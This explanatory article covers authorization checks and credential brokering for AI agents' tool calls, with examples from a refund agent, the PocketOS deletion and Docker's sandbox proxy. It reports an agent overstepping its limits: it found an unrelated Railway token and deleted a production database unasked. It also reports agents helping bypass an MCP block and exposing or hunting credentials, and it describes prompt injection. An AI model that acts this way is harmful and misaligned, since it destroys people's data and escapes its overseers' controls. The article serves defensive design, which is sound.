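# Where to place authorization checks on AI agents' tool calls, and why agents must not hold the credentials

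## How an agent's tool call is authorized

An AI agent is a language model that software, called the harness, runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out, and the model receives the result before making its next proposal. Agents act through tools, which are operations such as searching a database, sending an email or issuing a refund. A tool call is a structured request to run one named operation with given arguments. Authorization determines which calls are allowed. It needs separate attention because the credentials for the services behind the tools often permit much more than the agent's task requires.

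Computer scientists worked out most of the relevant principles in the 1970s and 1980s, for computers on which many people ran programs at the same time. Agents raise a similar problem because they have legitimate access to the systems they work with, nobody can predict their next action with certainty, and strangers can influence that action by writing text the model will read.

For example, a shop might run a support agent that answers customers and is allowed to refund up to 50 euros. The payment key that the refund tool uses can refund any amount and delete customer records.

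### One refund, step by step

A customer writes that a 40-euro lamp arrived broken. The harness passes the message to the model along with a list of the available tools, which gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments it takes. The model replies with a request to call the refund tool with an order number and an amount.

No money has moved yet, because the model has only produced text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the developer's code or the provider's servers, never the model itself, perform the operation and return the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* likewise has the application execute code between the model's request and its final answer. The shop can check a proposed call before it runs, but only if the shop controls the step between proposal and execution. Tools differ mainly in where their code runs, according to Anthropic's *Tool use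 with Claude*. When the provider runs a tool on its own machines, as Anthropic does with web search, the results arrive in the same response as the model's answer, and the developer's harness cannot stop the call before it runs.

The refund tool belongs to the shop, so the harness has to pass the request on. Many harnesses do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. An MCP server is a program that offers tools over this protocol and usually calls the real service behind them. The standard is in wide use: the Model Context Protocol project's release announcement (2026) put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. Under the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the harness would send roughly the following message for the lamp, plus some metadata:

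```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_payment",
    "arguments": { "order": "A-1073", "amount_eur": 40 }
  }
}
```

The message contains a tool name and two arguments, but no payment key. The MCP server translates the message into a request the payment service understands and attaches a credential, which is a key, token or password that makes a service accept a request. MCP also has rules for how a harness proves to a server that it may connect, but these are separate from the payment service's key.

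The shop's payment key is a bearer token, so it works for anyone who holds it, without proof that they are the intended holder. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), compare this kind of protection to a vault of diamonds with a single combination, where anyone with a copy of the combination can take any of the diamonds.

The payment service then checks that the key is genuine and permits refunds. Both are true, so it sends the customer 40 euros and reports success to the harness, which passes the report to the model. A refund of 400 euros would have gone through the same way, because the 50-euro limit is the shop's own rule and nothing in the chain so far checks it. Such a key is a broad secret, a credential that authorizes much more than the agent's task requires. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau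 and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch for an agent that must summarize the issues of one engineering project but has a credential that can read many projects. The service accepts a read of any of them as valid.

The easiest remedy is to write the limit into the agent's instructions. That usually works when the model reads the situation correctly and nobody is trying to mislead it. In a prompt injection attack, someone misleads the model by placing text where it will read it, such as in a customer's message, a web page or a database record, and wording that text to pass as an instruction. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, with no reliable marker to tell them apart. A limit in the prompt therefore depends on enforcement by the model, the same component the attacker is trying to mislead. Even without an attack,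 Millstone and colleagues point out, a cooperative agent can exceed its assignment because the credential allows it.

### Deciding, enforcing and supplying the credential

An authorization check has several parts, and it helps to consider them separately because they can be in different places and fail independently.

A policy decision point determines whether the rules allow a requested action. For example, it might return "no" for a support agent's request to refund 400 euros on order A-1073. A policy enforcement point holds the request, checks it with the decision point, and then allows or blocks it. Some component must also add the credential, such as a payment key, to a request that has been allowed.

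The standard account of the first two is *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), a guide by NIST, the US standards institute, to networks in which no request is trusted merely because it comes from inside. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by telling the enforcement point to open or close the connection. The administrator also generates any credential the session needs, so in NIST's design the decision point supplies the credentials.

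*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), an individual draft posted with the internet's standards body, the IETF, describes a broker outside the agent that keeps the real credentials. The design separates authorization decisions from credential delivery. The component that decides must never touch a credential, and the one that delivers credentials must never make the decision, so an intruder who takes over one does not gain the other. Hartman's division is the more useful one for agents because who holds the credentials matters as much as who applies the rules.

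NIST states that one program may play several of these roles. A few lines of code in the shop's MCP server could compare the amount with 50, refuse requests above that limit and attach the key to the rest.

The authorization decision is a computation on a description of the request, so it can run almost anywhere. It gives the same answer on the shop's server, in a cloud service or on an employee's laptop, provided it receives the same facts. But a denial has no effect unless something enforces it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) makes this point about systems that issue a signed certificate for each approved action of an agent. Unless the target accepts changes only from a component that verifies the certificate, an agent with its own standing credentials can bypass the procedure, and the certificate becomes only a record for later auditors. So when people argue about where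 to place the decision point, they are in practice choosing where enforcement happens and who holds the credential.

He and Yu list two attacks that exploit the gap between decision and enforcement. An agent may obtain approval for a harmless action and then submit a destructive one. In the shop, for example, it could get a refund of 40 euros approved and then request 400. The facts may also change after the approval, for example if a colleague refunds the lamp by hand. Their enforcement point therefore compares each request with the exact operation, target and parameters in the certificate, and rechecks the target's current state before acting.

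NIST notes that in every arrangement, a check cannot apply policy beyond its own position in the flow of traffic. It compares this to an airport, where security staff screen passengers at one checkpoint and everyone past it is equally trusted. NIST advises keeping that trusted area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to the thing it protects.

### What a check needs in order to hold

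The oldest of the relevant standards comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study assumes a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can run any program, which fits an agent under prompt injection fairly well. It proposes a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it.

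- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Under the second requirement, Anderson wrote, any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the other requirements too. In the shop, a nightly bookkeeping script that uses the payment key without passing the refund check would be such a program. Anderson's example of a real system that failed was GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. It confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended that restriction for most of its own code, which ran on users' behalf. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. A limit in an agent's prompt is weaker still, because text from outside can undermine it and nobody can analyse a language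 model completely enough to show that it will always apply the rule.

Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from this kind of experience. They called complete mediation, which requires checking every access to every object for authority, the primary underpinning of protection. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should distrust any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier answer, because permissions change. A second principle, least privilege, requires every program and user to work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. The shop's payment key badly violates this principle. If the payment service could issue a key good only for refunds up to 50 euros, a missed check would cost the shop little. With the broad key, the shop's protection depends entirely on every request being checked.

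By their principle of fail-safe defaults, a rule that lists permitted calls is safer than one that lists forbidden calls. A mistake in a list of permitted calls blocks a legitimate call and somebody soon complains, while a mistake in a list of forbidden calls may let something through unnoticed. A related practice is to fail closed, which means refusing requests when the check cannot be carried out.

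Saltzer and Schroeder presented all this as warnings, not absolute rules. They also described a structure much like a well-built refund tool. In a protected subsystem, only the subsystem's own programs can touch the data, and everyone else must call those programs at fixed entry points. The subsystem's owner can therefore enforce conditions that ordinary permissions cannot express. One of their examples is allowing access only on weekdays during office hours. A cap on refund amounts is the same kind of condition.

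Even a program that controls the only access to a resource can misuse that access by accident. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

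The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority and is led into using it for someone who does not. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from both the company and the user, with no way to state which it was using for a given file. Checking for suspicious file names would not have helped much, because new sensitive files could appear at any time and some requests to write in that directory were legitimate. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and authorizes its use. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

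The shop's refund tool is in the same position as the compiler because it uses the shop's key to act on arguments that a model chose after reading a customer's message. If a customer persuades the agent to request a 400-euro refund, the payment service receives a request that carries only the shop's authority. The authorization check therefore has to determine whether this agent may make this refund, since checking that the key is valid can't catch the problem.

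### Five questions about a placement

The shop can put its authorization check in four main places: the harness, a proxy on the network path between agent and tools, the MCP server that offers the refund tool, or the platform that runs the agent. Five questions help distinguish them.

1. Where does the check run? The location determines who could switch it off or alter it, and in particular whether the agent could.
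2. What can it see? A rule about amounts needs the amount. Since July 2026 MCP requests over the web have carried the tool's name in a header, so that network equipment can act on it without opening the message, but the name `refund_payment` is the same for 40 euros and for 400.
3. Who holds the payment key? It may be the agent's own environment, the component that performs the check, or a separate broker.
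4. What happens to a 400-euro refund? The request may stop before it reaches the payment service, wait for a human decision, or go through and leave only a log entry.
5. What happens if the agent calls the payment service directly? An agent that can write and run code has no need of the refund tool if it can find the key and open a connection, and a check inside the tool would never see that request.

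## Why a check fails if the agent can reach the credential by another route

An authorization check limits only the requests that reach it, so an agent that can read and use a copy of the shop's payment key can refund 400 euros no matter how careful the shop's policy is. The agent's access then depends on every key it can obtain.

### Effective authority

The shop keeps its real key in a credential broker outside the agent. Let P be the set of operations that the policy allows, and let A be the set that this key authorizes. A request through the broker succeeds only if its operation is in both sets, so this route gives the agent the operations in P ∩ A.

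Suppose the agent can also read and use other keys, k₁ to kₙ. Write K₁ for everything that k₁ allows, K₂ for everything that k₂ allows, and so on. Nothing compares a request made with these keys against the policy. The agent's effective authority E, meaning everything it is able to do, is therefore

E = (P ∩ A) ∪ K₁ ∪ K₂ ∪ … ∪ Kₙ

Everything in the first term is within P, so the check limits the agent to P only if the other keys allow nothing outside P. Rewriting the policy changes only the first term, so it cannot block an operation that another key allows.

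Suppose a payment service lets other programs call 40 API operations. The policy permits 3 of them, but the broker's key authorizes all 40.

| Other key the agent can use | Operations available to the agent | Of these, outside the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| A copy of the full key | 40 | 37 |
| A key for 5 operations, 2 of them permitted | 6 | 3 |
| A key for 2 permitted operations | 3 | 0 |

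An agent that can read even one copy of the full key can use all 40 operations, even if the shop tightened its policy from 3 operations to 1.

Identifying operations by name alone is too coarse for the shop, because refunds of 40 and 400 euros are the same API operation. For a rule about amounts, each element of the sets has to be an operation together with its arguments. Rules about running totals are even harder to enforce. If the shop allows one refund per order, an agent with a second key that only permits refunds under 50 euros can still refund the same lamp twice, because the check cannot count refunds that bypass it.

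The list of other keys must also include any that the agent can obtain by using the ones it already has. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026. An attacker's agent searched public code on GitHub, found a leaked application password and used it to sign in to Microsoft's identity service. Five minutes after starting the search, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store other keys and passwords. But a key adds nothing to E if the agent can read it but not use it, for example because a network restriction blocks every connection to the service that accepts it.

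### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The founder, Jer Crane, published the main account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. Crane writes that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

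The agent needed a Railway token for that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, and says he had no idea it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request with the token, and Railway's API deleted the volume, which held live customer data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. According to him, the newest copy PocketOS could still restore was three months old.

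The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He had publicly contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later he still did not know whether Railway could recover the data. Once the two men were in direct contact, Railway restored everything within 30 minutes, according to the ABC News report by Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*.

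Reports give different dates for the deletion. Crane's post of Saturday 25 April places it on the previous afternoon, and Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also gives 24 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", though the 25th was a Saturday, and Leib's chronology implies the Saturday. More importantly, the press reports mostly retell Crane's post, which includes an explanation that Crane asked the agent to write afterwards. In it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A language model composes such an explanation from the text in its context, so the explanation is weak evidence of what produced the call.

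Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine, that the token was valid for the whole account, and that the API ran the deletion at once with no way to undo it. He corrects Crane on the backups, which had only looked deleted in Railway's interface. Railway also keeps separate off-site copies for disaster recovery.

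Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab disagrees, listing tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The public evidence about the staging task, the credential mismatch and the agent's instructions is still Crane's account. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement when Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported the recovery.

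In the notation above, P for this task covered some changes to the staging environment, and K₁ covered everything in the Railway account. The agent's effective authority therefore included deleting the production volume, whatever limits PocketOS had placed on the staging work.

### Which placement would have stopped the call

A check inside Railway's MCP server would not have stopped the request, because the agent sent it straight to the API, which accepted the token from the file. Abdelwahab presents the server, which has a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, as a safer way for agents to use the platform.

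The harness was better placed to stop the deletion because it had to run the command that sent the request. But it would have needed to hold every command for a person's approval or recognise a destructive request inside free-form command text. A rule covering only named Railway tools would have missed the request. Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, described guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production systems, but they did not stop this command.

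A proxy on the network path could have blocked the request if the agent's machine had no other route to the internet. To block only requests like this one, the proxy would also have had to read the request body, because Railway's API receives very different operations at one web address and takes the operation's name from the body. A proxy that checks only the destination cannot distinguish a domain change from a volume deletion, so it would have to block all requests to Railway, including those needed for any legitimate staging work.

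The platform that runs the agent could have prevented the deletion by giving the agent a separate environment, as long as it did not copy the token in with the project's files. Crane describes the file that held the token only as unrelated to the task, while Cybersecurity News reports that the agent found the token by scanning the codebase. If so, a separate environment with a full copy of the code would also have contained the token.

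Every version of the request had to pass through Railway's own API, so Railway fixed the problem there. Volumes deleted through the API now remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted by a person in the dashboard already did. The agent has the same authority as before, but this use of it can be reversed. A similar delay would help the shop less, because it may never get a refund back from a customer, and it would not protect data that an agent has already read and sent elsewhere. PocketOS could have chosen a narrower token or kept the token away from the agent, but only Railway could change how the API handled deletions.

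### When the user supplies the second key

In November 2026 TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reported a case in which a person created the other route. A company's MCP connection appeared to keep an AI assistant out of certain pages in Confluence, a system for internal documents. An employee who wanted something from those pages asked the assistant whether a new API token would be another way in. The assistant confirmed that it worked, and after that the block on the MCP connection no longer mattered. P ∩ A was empty for those pages, but the employee's token put them into K₁.

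The case comes from NordLayer, a security vendor whose monitoring product recorded the session. TechRadar does not name the company involved or the assistant, and it is unclear whether the employee was allowed to read the pages. Even if the employee was, the company may have had a reason for the block, since it can trust its staff with a document and still not want the text sent to an AI provider. Confluence could not make that distinction, because the token was valid and did not identify who or what would read the result.

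TechRadar suggests that the employee may have wanted convenience, and recommends that companies offer approved routes as well as restrictions. If a company blocks access without offering an approved route, people have a reason to create keys that the check does not cover, and an agent can help them do it.

### How many keys are within reach

Stray keys like the one in the PocketOS case are common. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, searches public code on GitHub for them every year. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28,649,024 new secrets (credentials of any kind) in public commits (saved changes to a project's files) during 2025, 34 percent more than the year before. Of the secrets that were valid when GitGuardian found them in 2022, 64 percent still worked four years later.

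Those totals cover what developers published by mistake, but an agent inside a company mostly reads private files, so GitGuardian's figures for private material are more relevant. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 percent of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6 percent of public ones. It also analysed machines compromised by the malicious software Shai-Hulud 2, and found more than 10 secrets on 44 percent of them and more than 100 on 5 percent. The machines are not a random sample, and 59 percent of them were automated build servers, not developers' own computers. Not every secret gives broad access. Still, the n in the formula is often well above 1.

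Some of these keys are on the machine because of the agent. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, which specify the servers a harness connects to and how it connects. In announcing its report, GitGuardian (2026) attributes this partly to MCP server documentation that often recommends writing credentials directly into the file.

An approval prompt is a check on the agent's actions, but it can also leave a readable credential behind. When a developer approves a command in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the harness saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of this file, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. Anthropic told Cybernews that it was looking into ways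 to prevent this.

Agents also come across keys they do not need during ordinary work. In another NordLayer case that TechRadar describes, a coding assistant followed a project's instructions to get one access token from a configuration file that also held production passwords and a token for the personnel system. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant exposed more credentials by printing all the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs often use to pass credentials.

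Hiding a key in an obscure place gives little protection. GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated repository, some in old versions of files and on side branches, and gave the repository to an agent that had no special tool for finding secrets. Help Net Security reports that the agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a general view of the repository's security. One key it recovered had been in the project for only one commit before its owner deleted it.

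### Better models and firmer instructions

A more careful model or stricter instructions may not stop an agent from using a token it can reach. In GitGuardian's test, the model did decline to use the credentials it had found. But Crane anticipated the argument that a better model would have left the token alone, and rejected it because PocketOS was already running what he called the best model the industry sold, with explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. Developers have released stronger models since April 2026, so his case doesn't show how a current one would behave. However, other models did use exposed credentials they found during security tests in 2026, as OpenAI disclosed about its own.

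The rule the agent quoted in its explanation also had a gap. It forbade destructive commands in git, the software that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them, but deleting a volume through a hosting provider's API is not a git command. A sensible reader would extend the rule to cover the deletion, as the agent did when it explained itself afterward. Like any list of forbidden actions, the rule depended on its author thinking of the right ones.

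Better models and better rules reduce the probability that an agent will misuse a key, and researchers can measure how much prompt rules reduce it. They do not change E. Even a low probability matters because agents repeat tasks so often. Suppose an agent finds a key and misuses it in one task out of 10,000, and the shop runs 1,000 tasks a day. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one misuse within 30 days is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. An attacker can raise the rate by trying many wordings and reusing the one that works. A low rate may be good enough for a task whose worst outcome is a bad summary, but it is a poor basis for protecting a database or a payment account, where one failure can cost more than all the successful tasks have saved.

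Crane drew much the same conclusion from his own case. He argues that prompt instructions are only advisory, and that enforcement belongs in the API, the token system and the code that handles destructive operations.

### Narrower tokens

There is a good case that the real fault at PocketOS was the token's scope, and that the agent only exposed it. If the token could only add and remove domains, `volumeDelete` would have failed whatever the agent believed about staging. Narrow scoping also has an advantage over the four placements, because the service itself enforces the limit on every request by every route. In the formula, narrow scoping shrinks K₁ directly. If K₁ becomes small enough to fit inside P, the agent can hold the key without weakening a rule about individual operations.

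Getting K₁ that small is often impossible because a customer can use only the scopes the service offers. Abdelwahab describes Railway's workspace and project tokens by where they work, not by which operations they permit. A token for the production project might therefore still have been able to delete the production volume. This may be why Crane called the tokens unscoped while Railway pointed to several levels of scope. Crane wanted limits by operation and resource as well as by environment. The shop has the same problem with its payment service, whose key permits refunds of any amount. Even a service that could cap refunds at 50 euros would have no information about whether the lamp arrived broken.

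A token can also be narrow and still wrong for the task. If the PocketOS token had covered only domains, an agent on a staging task could still have removed a production domain and cut customers off from the software. That damage would have been easier to repair but just as far outside the agent's assignment. The token's scope would have matched the job Crane created it for, while P belonged to the job the agent was doing. A token's scope and P can differ in this way wherever an agent can read keys left over from other work.

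Narrowing one key also leaves the other keys on the machine unchanged, and the broadest of them may determine how much the agent can do. Someone also has to choose the narrow option each time. Railway had narrower tokens, but according to Abdelwahab, the broad one was the easiest to get. The shop should therefore ask for the narrowest key its payment service can issue, and still keep that key where the agent cannot read it. The narrow scope limits the damage if the agent gets the key anyway, and keeping the key from the agent lets the shop enforce conditions that no available scope can express.

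### What six national agencies advised

Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued jointly with cybersecurity agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The shop's use of a refund agent follows this advice only if the agent cannot exceed the 50-euro limit.

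Their more specific recommendations affect different terms of the formula. They recommend giving each agent only the privileges its task requires, which makes A and every K smaller. They want a central policy decision point to verify identity and authorization for each request while the agent is running, which enforces P on the requests that reach it. They also want organisations to replace static, long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, so that a leftover key's K is empty. They are cautious about prompts, warning that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

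In one of their scenarios, which is close to the shop's situation, a company has an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up accounts. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier and grants broad access once, at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, and because the agent keeps relying on the earlier authorization decisions, it can call account functions that should need a new check each time. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. In another scenario, which the agencies present as an example of the confused deputy, an agent approves purchases, and the logs look legitimate because every action carries the identity of a trusted agent.

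The guidance does not specify which component should hold the keys to the services behind the tools. It recommends that each agent have unique keys, but a key that proves an agent's identity to a broker does not have to give access to the payment service. An expiry date on the token would probably have been enough at PocketOS, where the token was left over from a different job. Expiry helps much less when the current job needs the key, because an agent that can read the shop's payment key while handling the lamp can use it for a 400-euro refund before it expires.

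## How credentials are kept out of the agent's reach

If the agent cannot read the payment key, another program has to use the key on its behalf. In credential brokering, the agent sends its request without the key, and a broker adds the key once the request has left the agent's environment. The payment service still receives the key, but the agent never has a copy to leak.

### A brokered request, step by step

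Infisical, a company that makes software for storing secrets, also makes an open-source broker called Agent Vault. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* describes a request to GitHub that passes through it. If the shop's agent called the payment service in the same way, the steps would be:

1. The agent's software builds a refund request and puts a placeholder such as `__payment_key__` where the key belongs. No service accepts the placeholder as a credential.
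2. A proxy setting in the agent's environment sends the request to the broker instead of the payment service.
3. The broker authenticates the agent, finds the rule for the payment service's address and decrypts the real key.
4. The broker replaces the placeholder with the key.
5. The payment service receives an ordinary request with a valid key and carries it out.
6. The response returns through the broker, and the agent receives the result without the key.

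The authorization decision belongs in step 3, when the broker has the whole request but has not yet attached the key. In Infisical's example, the broker decides by finding a rule for the destination. The shop's broker would need to consult a decision point that also checks the amount.

Some brokers give the agent a session token, which identifies the agent to the broker and works nowhere else. A thief who copies the token can still send requests through the broker, but can perform only the operations that both the policy and the key allow. The thief also has to reach the broker, which is one reason Infisical advises keeping it on a private network. Infisical also recommends running the broker on a separate machine, because containers on the same machine share an operating system kernel, and a successful attack on it could expose the keys.

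### Docker's sandbox proxy

Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated environments, includes a broker with its sandboxes for coding agents. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how the broker works on a developer's own computer. The real key stays on the host (the computer outside the sandbox), usually in the operating system's keychain. Inside the sandbox, the agent sees only a stand-in value such as `proxy-managed`. If the agent printed all its environment variables, as the coding assistant in the NordLayer case did, it would expose only that stand-in value.

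A proxy on the host intercepts each outgoing request. It determines whether the request is going to a service that the sandbox's configuration declares, which header should carry the credential, and what value to write there. If the request uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, the proxy overwrites the header before forwarding it:

```
Leaving the sandbox:  Authorization: Bearer proxy-managed
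Leaving the host:     Authorization: Bearer <the real key>
```

The proxy forwards unencrypted requests without adding a credential.

The proxy must check a request's destination before replacing the placeholder. Otherwise, an attacker could persuade the agent to send a request to the attacker's server, and the proxy would deliver the real key there. Docker therefore ties each credential to particular domains. When a sandbox uses a configuration package that Docker did not supply, the developer must approve the domains that may receive each credential. In an automated build, where nobody can answer the approval prompt, the sandbox starts without any credential that lacks approval.

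A key can also come back in a response, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. For one type of stored credential, which Docker calls custom secrets, the proxy masks the key in the response, including copies in three common encodings. Docker warns that this filter can't catch everything, since a service might split the key across several fields. The proxy also blocks partial responses to requests that use these secrets.

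The developer can have the proxy fetch a key from a password manager by running a command on the host. Docker tells developers to keep that command, and any files it loads, outside folders the sandbox can write to. Otherwise the agent could alter a program that the host later runs with access to the real key, and the broker would fail Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof. One optional setting is designed to send the real login token into the sandbox, which removes the isolation.

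Docker handles SSH, a protocol that developers use to sign in to code repositories, differently. The private key stays on the host, and programs in the sandbox send signing requests to the host. They can use the key as long as the host responds, but they cannot copy it.

### Three ways to give an agent access

Docker's proxy is an example of model A in Hartman's draft, which describes three ways for a broker to give an agent access to a service.

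In model A, proxying, every call passes through the broker, which attaches the real credential and returns the response. In model B, minting, the broker uses the real credential to obtain a new, narrowly scoped token that lasts seconds or minutes, and the agent calls the service directly with that token. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds can issue such tokens, and GitHub can issue them for selected repositories. In model C, lending, the broker gives the agent the real long-lived key and schedules it to be revoked when the task ends.

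| | A: proxying | B: minting | C: lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | No credential for the service | A short-lived token | The real key |
| Added delay | An extra network hop on every call | One request for each token | None |
| Compatibility | Any service | Services that issue short-lived tokens | Any service, if it can revoke the key |
| What a thief can take from the agent | Nothing the service accepts | A token that works until it expires | A key that works until revocation succeeds |

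Hartman recommends minting wherever the service supports it and advises against lending for anything new. The shop's payment service offers only its broad key, so minting is unavailable. Lending would let the agent refund any amount until the key was revoked, and revoking it would also cut off the nightly bookkeeping script, which uses the same key. Proxying is therefore the shop's remaining option.

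Proxying and minting differ less in delay and reliability than they appear to in the table. Minting also adds a round trip to every action if the agent requests a new token each time. An extra network hop matters little when a model takes seconds to propose each call, though Infisical points out that an agent can make hundreds of calls in a row and advises placing the broker close to the agent. Minting also has a single point of failure, although Hartman lists this as a weakness of proxying only. Under the draft's rules, no new tokens are issued while the deciding or delivering component is down, so agents with 60-second tokens would stop within about a minute.

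Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, argues for minting using the example of an agent that manages cloud systems. The agent reads performance metrics from Amazon's cloud, queries a database, opens tickets and sends chat messages. If it holds four standing credentials, an attacker who takes it over gets access to all four services at once. With minting, the agent might hold only a token that can read metrics for 60 seconds. Hartman writes that the attacker cannot move on to the other services because their credentials do not exist yet.

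That is true of an attacker who copies the token and uses it elsewhere. But an attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection can make it request the database credential as well, and the broker may well grant it because the agent's job includes querying the database. Sixty seconds can also be long enough for serious damage. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a one-minute token would have prevented it only if the token's scope excluded deleting volumes.

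### Deciding without holding the keys

In Hartman's design, an agent that wants a credential submits a signed request that names the service, the action, the resource, the scope and how long it needs access, and gives a reason in plain language. The policy decision point checks the agent's identity, compares the request with the policy and with the agent's usual behaviour, and may narrow the scope. It must ignore the stated reason, because a compromised agent could write whatever was most likely to win approval.

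If the decision point approves, it sends a signed decision with an exact scope and lifetime to the credential delivery point. The delivery point accepts only signed decisions. It fetches the real credential from storage, issues the token and immediately erases the credential from memory.

It makes sense to separate the decision point from the delivery point because the decision point has to process input that an attacker may have written. One threat Hartman lists is a crafted form that exploits a flaw in how the decision point evaluates policy. An intruder who succeeded couldn't copy the long-lived keys, because they aren't kept there, but could still use them by signing approvals for which the delivery point would mint tokens. A takeover of the delivery point is worse, and it is the only threat Hartman rates as critical.

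Minting has a further weakness, because the decision point receives only the agent's description of its planned action. The service then enforces the token's scope, which may be less specific than that description. If the payment service could mint tokens for refunds but couldn't limit the amount, an agent could get 40 euros approved and then refund 400, as in the attack He and Yu describe. A proxy can prevent this because the actual request passes through it, so it can compare the amount with the approval.

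Hartman's draft was due to expire on 30 September 2026, because Internet-Drafts last six months unless the author updates or replaces them. There is no sign of a second version or a successor, so the draft has probably lapsed. Its ideas are still in use. In July, *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) described the draft as the closest existing work to a new broker design.

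A broader framework, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), has advanced further. It combines existing standards into recommended practice for agents. By September 2026, the IETF's working group on the identity of software workloads had adopted it and replaced it with the group's own version.

The framework calls static API keys an antipattern and forbids giving the language model access to any credential, but it allows the harness, the software around the model, to hold tokens and present them to services. That may be enough for the shop's refund agent if it can only propose calls to named tools. But if a coding agent can run commands, those commands may be able to read whatever the harness can read, so the credentials have to be outside the environment where the commands run, as in Docker's design.

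### Binding a token to a key

Like any bearer token, a minted token can be used by anyone who steals it until it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell et al., 2023) defines a standard way to prevent this by binding the token to a cryptographic key pair, which consists of a private key for making signatures and a public key for checking them.

The program requesting access first creates a key pair. It sends the public key with its token request, in a short signed message called a proof. The authorization server, which issues tokens, binds the new token to that public key. Each time the program uses the token, it must add a fresh proof that covers:

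- the request's method and web address
- the time and a unique identifier
- a hash of the token, which is a short fingerprint computed from it

The service checks the signature, confirms that the proof's public key is the one bound to the token, and refuses the request if the method, address or hash does not match. A thief who has only the token cannot produce a valid proof.

This works only if the authorization server binds the token to a key and the service checks the proofs. Without the binding, the service has nothing to compare a proof with. Without the check, a thief can use the token alone, like any bearer token. A company that runs agents can program them to sign proofs, but it cannot make an outside service verify those proofs.

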